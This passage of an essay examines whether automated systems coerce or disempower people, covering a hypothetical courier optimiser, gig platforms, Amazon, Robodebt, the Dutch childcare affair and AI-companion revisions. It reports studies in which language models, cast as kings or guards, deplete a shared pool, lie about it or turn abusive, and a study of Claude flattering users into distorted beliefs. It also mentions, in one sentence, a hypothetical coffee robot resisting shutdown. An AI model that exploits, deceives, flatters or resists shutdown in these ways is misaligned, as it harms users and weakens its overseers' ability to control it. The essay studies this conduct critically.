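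A more radical option is to stop asking about intentions. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* defends the view that manipulation doesn't require intention, but acknowledges that this view may count too many kinds of influence as manipulation. In one example, someone's influence fills a man called Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the early days of a former relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him.

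An intention-free account of coercion would have a similar problem, because people often leave one another without acceptable alternatives. Someone who rents the last affordable flat in town may do this to the next applicant, but he doesn't coerce her. Renting it would have served him just as well if nobody else had wanted it. In version 3, by contrast, the penalty persists because couriers give in to it. That is a reason to treat the optimiser's rule differently from an accident, even if the optimiser has no beliefs about couriers.

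### The program or the firm?

Some people resist the idea of machine intentions because it might let companies escape responsibility. If the optimiser coerced the courier, the firm could present itself as a bystander. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that humans would remain responsible even if the law treated what an AI system does as intentional for specific legal purposes. They think the law can do this without granting the system personhood, consciousness or moral standing.

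The alternative is to ascribe the intention to the firm as a group agent. If the late shifts were certain to be filled, both the optimiser and the firm would drop the penalty, because the optimiser sets the firm's rankings. The behavioural test may therefore show that something in the arrangement aims to fill the shifts by penalising refusals, but not whether it is the optimiser or the firm.

Whether the firm intends the penalty then depends largely on whose knowledge counts as the firm's. The managers do not know about the penalty, so if the firm knows only what its managers know, it is like Louis and does not intend it. But we often say that a company knew something because one of its departments did. If the optimiser is like a department, the firm knows what the optimiser has learned, and it intends the penalty even though no human there knows about it. This is less convincing if the optimiser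 has learned only that a certain setting works, because a department that knew only that could tell the board little about the penalty.

For version 3, the firm still seems a better candidate for the coercer than the optimiser does. The firm set the goal, gave the optimiser control over the rankings and can take that control away. If it replaced the optimiser with a rival product and the new program found the same penalty, the aim would have outlasted the program that supposedly had it. But if the coffee robot resisted its owner's attempts to switch it off, its aim would conflict with the owner's, and it would be strange to say that the owner, or an organisation including both of them, intended the resistance. The case for attributing intentions to a system gets stronger the more it acts against the people who deploy it.

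Even so, an intention would not make version 3 coercion on Nozick's account, which also requires a knowing threat.

### A king and a shared pool

Perhaps a system's aims matter less than its position, and almost any system with enough power over others would use it against them. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested something close to this with eleven language models. In each game, four agents running on the same model drew money from a shared pool of 120. A game lasted up to 12 rounds and worked as follows:

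- Each agent took a multiple of 3, normally up to 30.
- Whatever was left doubled before the next round, up to a maximum of 120.
- If less than 12 was left, the pool collapsed.
- Each agent's score for the round was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what was left.

In the equal game, all four agents chose at the same time. In the other three games, one agent chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "boss" could take at most 30, like everyone else. A "king" could take everything that remained. In the last game, the king also announced the size of the pool before the others chose, and could lie about it.

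Suppose the first three agents take 15 each, which leaves 75. The king's choice then has these effects:

| King takes | Left in the pool | King's score | Score of each other agent | Next round's pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 45 | 10 + 11.25 = 21.25 | 5 + 11.25 = 16.25 | 90 |
| 75 | 0 | 25 + 0 = 25 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 |

If the king takes everything in the pool, it gains 5, each of the others loses 15, and the game ends. The king would score 240 over 12 rounds if everyone kept taking 15, so emptying the pool early is a bad choice even for a king that cares only about its own score. In the final round, however, emptying the pool gives the king the highest score.

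Borah ran each game five times per model and counted how many runs lasted all 12 rounds. The drops below are relative to each model's own result in the equal game and are averaged across models.

| Game | Runs that lasted, six main models | Average fall, six main models | Average fall, all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 90% | | |
| Boss | 47% | 53% | 35% |
| King | 23% | 77% | 73% |
| King who can lie | 13% | 87% | 87% |

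To check whether the models were imitating stories about greedy kings, Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A" in the king game and ran it again on two models. The results hardly changed. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the pool still collapsed within about one round in all five runs, and with the larger GPT-4o it still lasted 12 rounds every time. The labels do not seem to explain the behaviour of these two models, but Borah did not run this check on the other nine.

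The difference between those two models also shows that position alone does not decide what happens. GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash, a Google model, both sustained the pool in every run as king. A GPT-4o-mini king took 72 of the 78 left in the pool, after correctly working out its score for that round but ignoring the remaining eleven rounds. The model could do the arithmetic, since it got every answer right in a separate quiz on how much an agent could sustainably take.

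GPT-4o's restraint was at least partly strategic. In one run it took nothing in the first round, and wrote that this would encourage the peasants to behave sustainably. In the last round its king typically took about 75, on the grounds that the pool no longer needed to recover. When the king could lie, GPT-4o's pool lasted in only three of five runs. People in this position do not always take all they can either. Borah based the game on a single-round laboratory experiment, in which restraint could bring no later reward. The 19 human kings in that experiment took 18.16 on average.

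How long the pool lasted depended heavily on what the rules allowed. Across the six main models, it lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. GPT-5 kept it going for all 12 rounds as a boss but for only 3.8 on average as a king. As boss, it took about 30 a round and the workers took about 9 each, for a total of 57, which was below the 60 from which the pool could recover. Borah points out that the limit of 30 changes only what the agent can do, not its preferences or stated intent. This supports the structural account's focus on the powers that come with a role, although the role does not determine how every model will use them.

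The king's power also affected the others before the king did anything, which fits Pettit's account. Peasants running on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, argued that the king would almost certainly take whatever they left, so each of them took the maximum of 30. That left 30 in the pool, and the next round's pool would have been only 60 even if the king had taken nothing.

Each game had only five runs, and the models in each group were identical. The agents also could not talk to one another, form alliances or punish anyone, all of which help real communities protect shared resources.

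### The guard and the prisoner

An earlier simulation, in *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), put more weight on the roles themselves. It was modelled on the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which college students played guards and prisoners until the researchers stopped it because of the guards' abuse. That experiment is controversial, so it is weak evidence about what roles do to people.

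In the simulation, one language model played a guard and another played a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The researchers generated 2,000 conversations with five openly available models, but dropped two of the models because they usually failed at the task, for instance by swapping roles. Automatic classifiers then scored the remaining conversations for toxicity, harassment and violence.

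Hostile behaviour often appeared even when the prompts gave neither agent a personality, which suggests that the roles could be enough to produce it. But "guard" and "prisoner" are loaded words, and the experiment had no version with neutral labels like Borah's. Compared with a guard that had no personality, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by about 25 percentage points and a respectful one lowered it by about 12. A peaceful prisoner did not calm an abusive guard, and on average the guard was slightly more toxic towards peaceful prisoners. Whoever writes the guard's instructions therefore has a good deal of control over how it treats the prisoner, which is a point in favour of treating the system as a means.

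### Taking, insulting and coercing

The two simulations show that some models misuse a strong position without being told to, but this misuse is not necessarily coercion. A king who empties a shared pool leaves the peasants much worse off, but he demands nothing from them, and he may take everything whether they have been greedy or restrained. A guard's insult is coercion only if it comes with a demand and a penalty for refusing.

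A small change to the commons game would add coercion. Suppose the king could threaten to empty the pool if any peasant took more than 3. If the pool was all the peasants had to live on, and they each took 3 when they would otherwise have taken 15, he would have coerced them by most of the accounts that require an intention. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inter-Agent Influence* that models can use leverage over other AI agents when told to, though with smaller and less consistent effects than deception.

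In one respect, the optimiser in version 3 is closer to coercion than any of Borah's kings. Its penalty falls only on couriers who decline late shifts, and if all couriers would accept those shifts without the penalty, there would be no reason for the optimiser to keep it.

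## Are workers and benefit claimants coerced by automated systems?

The courier's case stipulates what each firm knew about its ranking rule. With a real system, investigators have to find that out, and they often need legal powers to do so. They have done this most thoroughly for two welfare scandals, in Australia and the Netherlands. For work managed by software, the evidence comes from drivers' own data, a survey and a US Senate inquiry. These cases differ in what people lost by refusing, whether they could appeal, and how long the people in charge had known what the system was doing.

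### What it costs a driver to say no

Until early 2023, Uber's British drivers could check how the company worked out their pay. The fare depended on distance and time, and Uber kept a fixed share, which had risen from 20% to 25%. Uber then introduced "dynamic pricing", starting in London. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the probability of a cancellation, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers also stopped seeing what the passenger had paid.

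*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the change using records that 258 drivers obtained from Uber under data protection law. The records cover 1.5 million trips. The table gives average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel and insurance.

| Hours counted | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
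| Only time driving to or with a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change to dynamic pricing and 21 earned more. Pay for time on the road hardly fell, so drivers earned less mainly because they waited longer without pay. All of them had volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, and passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing. Binns and colleagues therefore do not claim that dynamic pricing caused the fall in earnings.

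A pay cut is not coercion in itself, because it comes with no demand. A driver might be coerced, though, when he wants to turn down a trip. In a workshop with 15 drivers, one described rejecting two trips, getting no more offers, and wondering whether the system was ignoring him. He then thought he had better accept the next trip "whether it suits me or not".

He could not tell whether Uber's software penalised him for declining trips. Drivers whose hourly pay held up after the change tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered. But that could happen even if the software ignored past refusals, because a driver who declines a trip waits unpaid for the next one.

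If there is a hidden penalty, the driver is in much the same position as the courier in version 3, who has to work out the optimiser's rule from the shifts she stops getting. If there is no penalty, he is giving in because of a false belief. His choice could still be non-voluntary by Olsaretti's definition, but nobody has threatened him. Either way, Uber could end the uncertainty by publishing how it treats refusals.

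The new pricing also made it harder to judge which trips were worth refusing. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on each year's trips and used it to predict pay in the next year. It explained about 84% of the variation in 2022 but did worse in 2023 than guessing the average. In 2024, after training on a year of dynamic pricing, it explained 89%. Drivers' experience was also a poor guide for a while, though they may have been able to relearn what to expect.

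When drivers objected to the new terms, Uber could reply that they had consented. One driver recalled challenging the company over its share of a fare and being told that he had seen the price upfront and accepted it. Another said that drivers had agreed to dynamic pricing only because they had no other option. If that is true, the first driver's acceptance does little to show that he wasn't coerced.

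Some platforms tie job offers to past behaviour more clearly. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) examines seven that operate in the United States, including Uber, DoorDash and Amazon Flex. It describes software that adjusts how many jobs workers get, and how well those jobs pay, according to measures such as customer ratings, punctuality and the share of offers they accept. This is essentially the courier's ranking rule. A company that rewards a high acceptance rate to get unpopular jobs done is like the manager in version 1, while one that only wants to predict who will turn up is closer to version 2.

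### Deactivation and the freedom to log off

The most severe penalty is "deactivation", in which the platform closes or suspends a worker's account. In 2023 Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas. Sixty-five were fearful or very fearful of deactivation, and 40 had experienced it at least once. The platforms eventually cleared nearly half of those 40 of wrongdoing. Workers generally had to appeal through the app, or by email to call-centre staff with little authority to reverse the decision. Most of those deactivated said they had received no explanation or an inadequate one.

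"Accept more trips or lose your account" is a clear threat. But a worker who does not know what triggers deactivation cannot avoid it by complying, so she can only be careful about everything, including whether to complain. Her situation is closer to domination than to coercion, because the platform can end her income more or less at will and she has no effective way to contest the decision. It fits Muldoon and Raekstad's account of algorithmic domination well.

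Workers vary greatly in whether they have an acceptable alternative. Most of the Texans surveyed were in a weak position. Their median pay was $5.12 an hour after deducting expenses and the value of benefits that employees normally receive, and 44 of them could not have covered a $400 emergency. But they were not a random sample, and Human Rights Watch warns against generalising from them.

The platforms advertise flexibility, and many workers can take advantage of it. In a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 31% of current or recent platform workers in the US said platform work was their main source of income. A student who drives on Saturdays can log off when the offers are bad, and if she were deactivated she would lose some spending money. Deactivation would be much worse for a full-time driver who is behind on his car payments, so the same rule could coerce him without coercing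 the student.

Platforms also differ in how they treat workers. Binns and colleagues cite an ethnographic study of the delivery app Wolt, whose workers found its management less harsh than Uber's. Workers' vulnerability also depends heavily on what support they have when they lose work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO labor treaty should protect all gig workers* (2026) describes a bicycle courier in Scotland who had to rely on friends and family when he could not work for six months after an attacker broke his arm. If couriers had sick pay and unemployment insurance, they would have less to fear from losing an account, even if the software did not change.

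### The pace of work in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's warehouse workers have a better idea of what the company wants from them. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), which the committee's majority staff wrote under Senator Bernie Sanders, describes three measures:

- how many times an hour a worker completes a task, known as her "rate"
- how long each task takes, known as "takt time"
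- how long she spends not actively working, known as "time off task"

According to the committee, Amazon disciplines people who work too slowly. The company denies that it sets quotas. If the committee is right, Amazon intends the pressure, because it disciplines people to make them work faster. It is harder to determine what Amazon knew about injuries.

In 2021, an internal Amazon study called Project Elderwand estimated how much repetitive work people could do before they were more likely to injure their lower backs. For workers who take items off shelves, the limit was 1,940 movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds. A Senate committee found that Amazon never enforced this limit. *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, an article reproduced by the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, attributes the decision to concern about "customer experience".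 An earlier study, Project Soteria, examined what happened when Amazon paused discipline for slow work during the pandemic and gave people more time off. It recommended changes to both policies, but Amazon's leadership rejected the recommendations.

Amazon disputes the committee's interpretation. It replied that "technical reasons" had ruled out the software proposed by Project Elderwand, and that a pilot had shown the intervention to be ineffective (ABC News, *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*). It also called the Soteria paper "analytically unsound" (Common Dreams). A second internal team had suggested that workers' "frailty" explained the injuries.

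The committee heard from nearly 500 workers, but they came forward themselves, and people who have been hurt are more likely to do that. The internal studies are better evidence of what Amazon knew. Even if their conclusions were wrong, they would have given the company reason to look further.

Amazon does not intend the injuries under the test that separated the terror bomber from the tactical bomber, since the pace would serve it just as well if nobody got hurt. If the committee is right, though, Amazon foresaw them. By the same test, Amazon would have intended the pressure to work fast.

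Pressure on an Amazon worker to meet a target is not necessarily coercion. Employers may usually discipline someone for working slowly, so by Wertheimer's test the worker may be no worse off than she ought to be. But American law also requires employers to provide a safe workplace. If she can meet her target only by exceeding a safe limit, Amazon is threatening to punish her for insisting on something it owes her. Whether she can reasonably refuse still depends on what other jobs she could get.

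### How Robodebt turned earnings into debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The agency took a person's earnings for the whole year from tax records.
2. It divided them by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
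3. It compared this average with what she had reported earning in each fortnight when she received benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited her to prove that she had not under-reported her earnings.
5. If she could not, it demanded repayment.

The second step causes the error. Australian benefits depend on what someone earns in a particular fortnight, and many claimants have irregular work. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

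Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. For the other half, she correctly reports no earnings and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Assume for simplicity that the benefit falls by 40 cents for every dollar earned.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
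| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | Not claimed | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

She owes nothing, but the calculation produces a debt of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200. The error comes from averaging, which keeps her annual income correct but assigns half of it to months when she had no income, the only months in which she claimed benefits.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, demanded from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. The government has since counted more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

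The scheme did not need any AI. It matched two sets of records, divided annual income by 26 and generated letters. A machine-learning model might have made the debts harder to explain, but people would have faced the same demand for money.

The government told people to prove their past earnings or repay the money, which was plainly a threat. The Self-Employed Australia website, which reproduces parts of the Royal Commission's report, also describes an automatic 10% penalty, which would add A$520 in the example. Someone who still had her payslips had an acceptable alternative to paying, because she could refute the claim, though doing so would take time and cause some worry. That alternative might not have been available to someone whose former employer had closed. The scheme reached back to earnings from 2010–11, so people could be looking for payslips several years old.

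Getting help was difficult. Some letters gave no telephone number and did not explain how the debt had arisen, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. People could appeal to a tribunal, and many of its first-tier decisions rejected averaging, but the government kept using it for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing important first-tier decisions on an accessible platform. Without such a platform, claimants could not easily learn that others in their position had already won.

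Under most intent-based accounts, Robodebt could count as coercion even if every official had believed the debts were real. The government wanted people to pay and used the prospect of debt collection to make them do so. A sincere mistake would show only that the government did not intend to take money people didn't owe. Similarly, a man who threatens his neighbour to get back a ladder he wrongly thinks is his still means to pressure the neighbour, though his mistake may make him less blameworthy.

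### What Australian officials had been told

The officials who designed Robodebt had good reason to doubt the debts before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services ran the payments and proposed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy. The National Anti-Corruption Commission sets out the history, including the Royal Commission's earlier findings.

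| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advise that averaging may not be consistent with the law |
| February 2015 | A minute to the minister acknowledges, on the Royal Commission's reading, that averaging needs new legislation and will probably misstate fortnightly income |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approves a proposal that does not mention averaging or the legal problem |
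| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, concludes that the scheme is operating lawfully |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging do not comply with the law |
| November 2019 | The government announces that it will stop raising debts solely from averages |

A pilot of Robodebt had produced errors in 95% of cases, mostly overstating what people owed, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*. The full scheme still went ahead in September 2016.

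The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, so the Ombudsman's favourable conclusion is weaker evidence than it seems that an honest observer could have thought the scheme lawful. The Commission also found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015. It called both officials' behaviour serious corrupt conduct but did not have enough admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including the minister at the time and the head of Human Services.

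So people in the government knew different things. The cabinet committee approved a proposal that left out the main problem, much as the committee in the first section approved staffing software from a page of summary figures. Officials who later relied on the Ombudsman could honestly say that an independent body had checked the scheme. But others in the government knew about the problem, and some of them kept it from the people who needed to know.

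Some officials may also have persuaded themselves that the debts were real. According to the extracts on the Self-Employed Australia website, later internal legal advice seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption". It was also circular, because it took the result of the calculation as evidence that the calculation was right.

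The public explanation of Robodebt changed as more evidence came out. In 2021 the Federal Court judge said ministers and senior officials "should have known" that averaging was unreliable, which describes negligence. NSW Courts took the headline of *Federal Court Labels Illegal Robodebt Extortion Scheme a "Massive… Stuff-Up"* from his judgment. Two years later, the head of the Royal Commission wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, in a preface quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The National Anti-Corruption Commission then heard from more than 40 witnesses before reaching its findings in 2026.

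The new evidence led to more compensation for the victims. The original 2021 settlement did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered, as SBS reported, and the claimants' lawyers appealed it. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it.

This evidence shows that some officials knew of a serious risk that the demands were unlawful, and that the government kept making them. It does not prove that anyone wanted to take money from people who owed nothing, because someone can hide legal advice without intending that harm. Robodebt therefore resembles version 2 of the courier's case, in which the firm finds out what its rule does and keeps it. Robodebt is clearer than version 2 in one respect, because the government also meant to make people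 pay.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (Dutch News, 2024) reports that parents sometimes had to repay everything they had ever received because of the smallest mistake. According to NL Times (2020), this could happen if they filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their share of the childcare bill. Parents lost their allowance without being told why, and officials treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion.

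The size of the penalty depended little on the size of the mistake. Suppose a couple received €10,000 towards childcare and should have paid €1,000 themselves, but could show that they had paid only €700. The tax office might demand the whole €10,000 back because of the missing €300.

Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one mother's case, which shows what could happen to people who refused. The tax office stopped all her benefits and ordered the couple to repay €1,500 a month, which was more than she earned. When they fell behind, fines raised the debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. The same article reports that courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, while the other Dutch News article gives over 1,600.

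The total number of victims is also uncertain. NL Times (2026) reported in June that the government had paid compensation to about 20,000 parents who were not entitled to it. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not reach a well-founded conclusion without reassessing every file. Early in the scheme, officials assumed that the records of letters sent to parents were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had never received one.

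Not all of this harm was coercion. A parent who lost her allowance over a mistake she did not know she had made was not giving way to a threat. The coercion began when the tax office demanded repayment and penalised people for falling behind. Even then, some parents could not comply. A demand for more than someone's whole income can ruin her without getting her to pay it. It may get her to do other things, such as sell her car or borrow from relatives, which raises the same difficulty as the case of the mafia boss whose victim pawns her guitar.

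The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), whose title means "Blind to people and justice", describes failures by all three branches of government. Parliament passed poor laws and did not fix them, in some cases for almost two decades. Officials treated mistakes as fraud and used risk profiles that made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion. Administrative courts knew about the devastating results and did not protect people. As with Robodebt, the harm did not depend on modern AI. Risk profiles affected whom officials investigated, but the demand for full repayment came from the law and how officials and judges applied it.

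Although many bodies were involved, the affair differs from version 4, where no firm controls the whole penalty, because a single tax office sent each family the entire bill. Parliament could have changed the law that allowed this, and the courts could have protected families better. Because several bodies could have intervened, it is harder to say who is most to blame, but this does not mean that nobody was in control.

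The agencies also had a financial reason to continue, because they justified their anti-fraud work with business cases that counted recovered benefits as a gain. The parliamentary committee found that this encouraged them to look for fraud even where there was none. Robodebt had a similar target, with projected savings of about A$1 billion from 866,857 checks. Like the optimiser's goal of reducing late deliveries, a savings target can reward penalties even if nobody wants to impose them. The welfare agencies, however, employed people who could see what was happening to claimants.

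### Did anyone really not know?

In both welfare scandals, people with authority had clear warnings while the system was still running. People with authority at Amazon seem to have had them too, if the committee has read the company's internal studies correctly. These cases are good evidence that organisations can knowingly maintain coercive pressure while describing the harm as an accident. But in each case an organisation made the demands and could have withdrawn them, so the cases give only weak support to the idea of coercion without a coercer.

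However, organisations may know less often than the record suggests. Governments set up major inquiries when they already suspect something has gone badly wrong, and investigators with thousands of documents will often find that somebody raised a concern. A penalty that nobody has noticed, like the one in version 3, is unlikely to lead to an inquiry, so we cannot tell from two scandals how common such penalties are.

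A warning also doesn't prove that everyone in charge knew. It matters how specific the warning was and whether it reached someone who could act on it. The legal advice on Robodebt was specific and reached people working on the proposal. A complaint in a drivers' forum that "the app punishes you" might be one of thousands, and an engineer could reasonably want better evidence before believing it. An engineer who had the data to check and never looked would have less excuse.

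Competition among drivers is the strongest candidate for pressure that nobody controls. Drivers at the workshop held by Binns and colleagues complained about a large influx of recruits. Uber does not pay for waiting time, so an extra waiting driver costs it very little. With so many drivers available, each is reluctant to decline a badly paid trip because another will take it. Similarly, the couriers could decline late shifts if they all did so, but not individually.

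Uber decides how many drivers to admit and whether to pay them while they wait. It also has 76% of the US ride-hailing market, according to Human Rights Watch, so it could improve the terms for most drivers there without waiting for its rivals. The case for coercion without a coercer would be stronger in a market with many small platforms, where any platform that paid for waiting time would lose passengers to cheaper competitors.

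## Can people lose power to AI without being pressured at all?

People who ask a chat assistant what to do, like the answer and act on it may lose some of their ability to direct their own lives. Most of them could ignore the advice without penalty, whereas Uber's drivers and Robodebt's claimants had something to fear if they refused. Institutions could also stop paying attention to people simply because they no longer need them. "Coercion" seems the wrong word for either loss, since nobody is penalised for refusing. But a person who has lost enough alternatives is easy to coerce, so these losses can be hard to distinguish from coercion.

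### Handing decisions to a chat assistant

The best evidence about individual users comes from Sharma and colleagues. Two of the four authors, including Sharma, who led the project, work at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude. The team analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

- **Distorted beliefs.** A user suspects that his colleagues are stalking him, and Claude tells him this is "CONFIRMED".
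- **Distorted value judgments.** A user lets Claude decide whether her partner is a good person and whether she should leave him.
- **Distorted actions.** A user asks what to text someone he is dating, sends Claude's wording unchanged and comes back for the next message.

To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were almost irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind. For example, regularly asking Claude "tell me if I'm a good person" counts as moderate, and trusting only Claude's ethical guidance counts as severe.

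Over 95% of Opus's ratings on a test set fell within one level of human ratings. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with a rating of "severe". The rates in Anthropic's own summary of the study are therefore best read as rough estimates.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
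| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe potential for distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

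Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which do not disempower anyone by themselves. The most common was vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or a bereavement, which was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations. The others were emotional attachment to Claude (1 in 1,200), reliance on it to get through the day (1 in 2,500) and treating it as an authority (1 in 3,900), which some users did by calling it "Master". Conversations with more of any factor generally had more disempowerment potential.

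Claude did not usually push people into any of this. It most often distorted beliefs by flattering users and agreeing with what they already thought, and it rarely made things up. Users asked for verdicts and scripts, and seldom objected to what they got. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude obliged. The study's evidence about how users behaved supports that description, though it is also convenient for the company because it puts part of the cause on the customer.

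Some users' reliance on AI is less clearly voluntary than others'. About a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance came from people whose other support had collapsed because their friends and family were absent, estranged or rejected. If one of these people consults Claude before every decision because she has nobody else to ask and cannot cope alone, her choice may be non-voluntary by Olsaretti's definition. But nobody has coerced her, just as nobody coerces Daisy when the desert keeps her in her city.

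### What users think of it

Users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more thumbs up than average. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential.

The pattern changed when there were signs that users had actually been disempowered. Ratings fell below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", but users who had taken on false beliefs continued to rate the conversations highly. This makes sense, because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy will think Claude helped them see it. User ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether someone has been disempowered, especially when the person has been thoroughly misled.

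A company that trained its assistant to maximise thumbs up might therefore teach it to take over people's decisions without anyone wanting that. Sharma and colleagues tested a related worry on a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so the preference model did not reward disempowerment as raw ratings might, but it did not discourage it either.

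The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues could not tell why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have sent less feedback about those mistakes, leaving other conversations as a larger share of the sample.

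### Dependence or growing ability?

Disempowerment potential can exist without observed harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a patient's position with a doctor who controls her prescriptions and largely shapes how she understands her own health. This potential exists even if the doctor always does what is best for her. They found signs that beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and signs of distorted actions in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600). These rates are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude.

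A more basic objection is that a single conversation cannot show which way a person is heading. *Autonomy Is Not Friction* (2026), a direct reply to the study, calls this a "snapshot-trajectory mismatch". Two people might have identical conversations in January, each asking Claude to write a difficult email to their landlord. By June, one has picked up the tone and writes her own, while the other can't answer a text without help. According to *Autonomy Is Not Friction*, a classifier that treats both conversations as risky will mislabel some people's progress as dependence. This will especially harm neurodivergent users and people affected by trauma, who may rely on steady support to think clearly.

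This is a good objection to using the ratings to decide when an assistant should refuse to help. It weakens the study's main finding less, because the people who wrote that they regretted what Claude had talked them through were describing something that had already happened. The mismatch can also hide harm, since someone who asks "should I send this now?" twenty times a week might get a rating of "mild" every time.

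Statistics on how widely people use AI also would not show whether they are losing power to it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they are not necessarily disempowered, and suggests interviewing people about what they use it for. Sharma and colleagues also call for interviews, as well as randomised trials and studies that follow people across many conversations.

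The typical user in this study has not been coerced. The person who sent Claude's message to his ex complains that it was not really his, but he could have written his own or sent nothing, and he would have been no worse off for turning down Claude's draft.

### Companions that a company can rewrite

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. The company that runs it can change it, and users who have grown attached to it cannot ignore the change as they could ignore bad advice. In February 2023, Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion app Replika. Afterwards, users found the companions they had talked to for months or years "cold", or "a different person".

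Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that the problem began before the update. In a friendship, each friend speaks for herself, and no outsider can rewrite how she behaves or replace her while the friendship continues. The company behind an AI companion, however, decides how it responds, can alter it overnight, and can swap the underlying model while the chat history stays in place, all from outside the relationship. The user can complain to her companion, but it did not make the change and cannot answer for it.

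Parents who hire a nanny also control a relationship from outside, since they set her hours and duties and can dismiss her. But they cannot change her character. If they dislike it, they have to find another nanny, and the child will know that a different person has arrived. Lange also draws a comparison with *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane were told about the arrangement, she would still have nobody in the courtship to hold to those words. For the same reason, Lange does not think a notice in the terms of service solves the problem.

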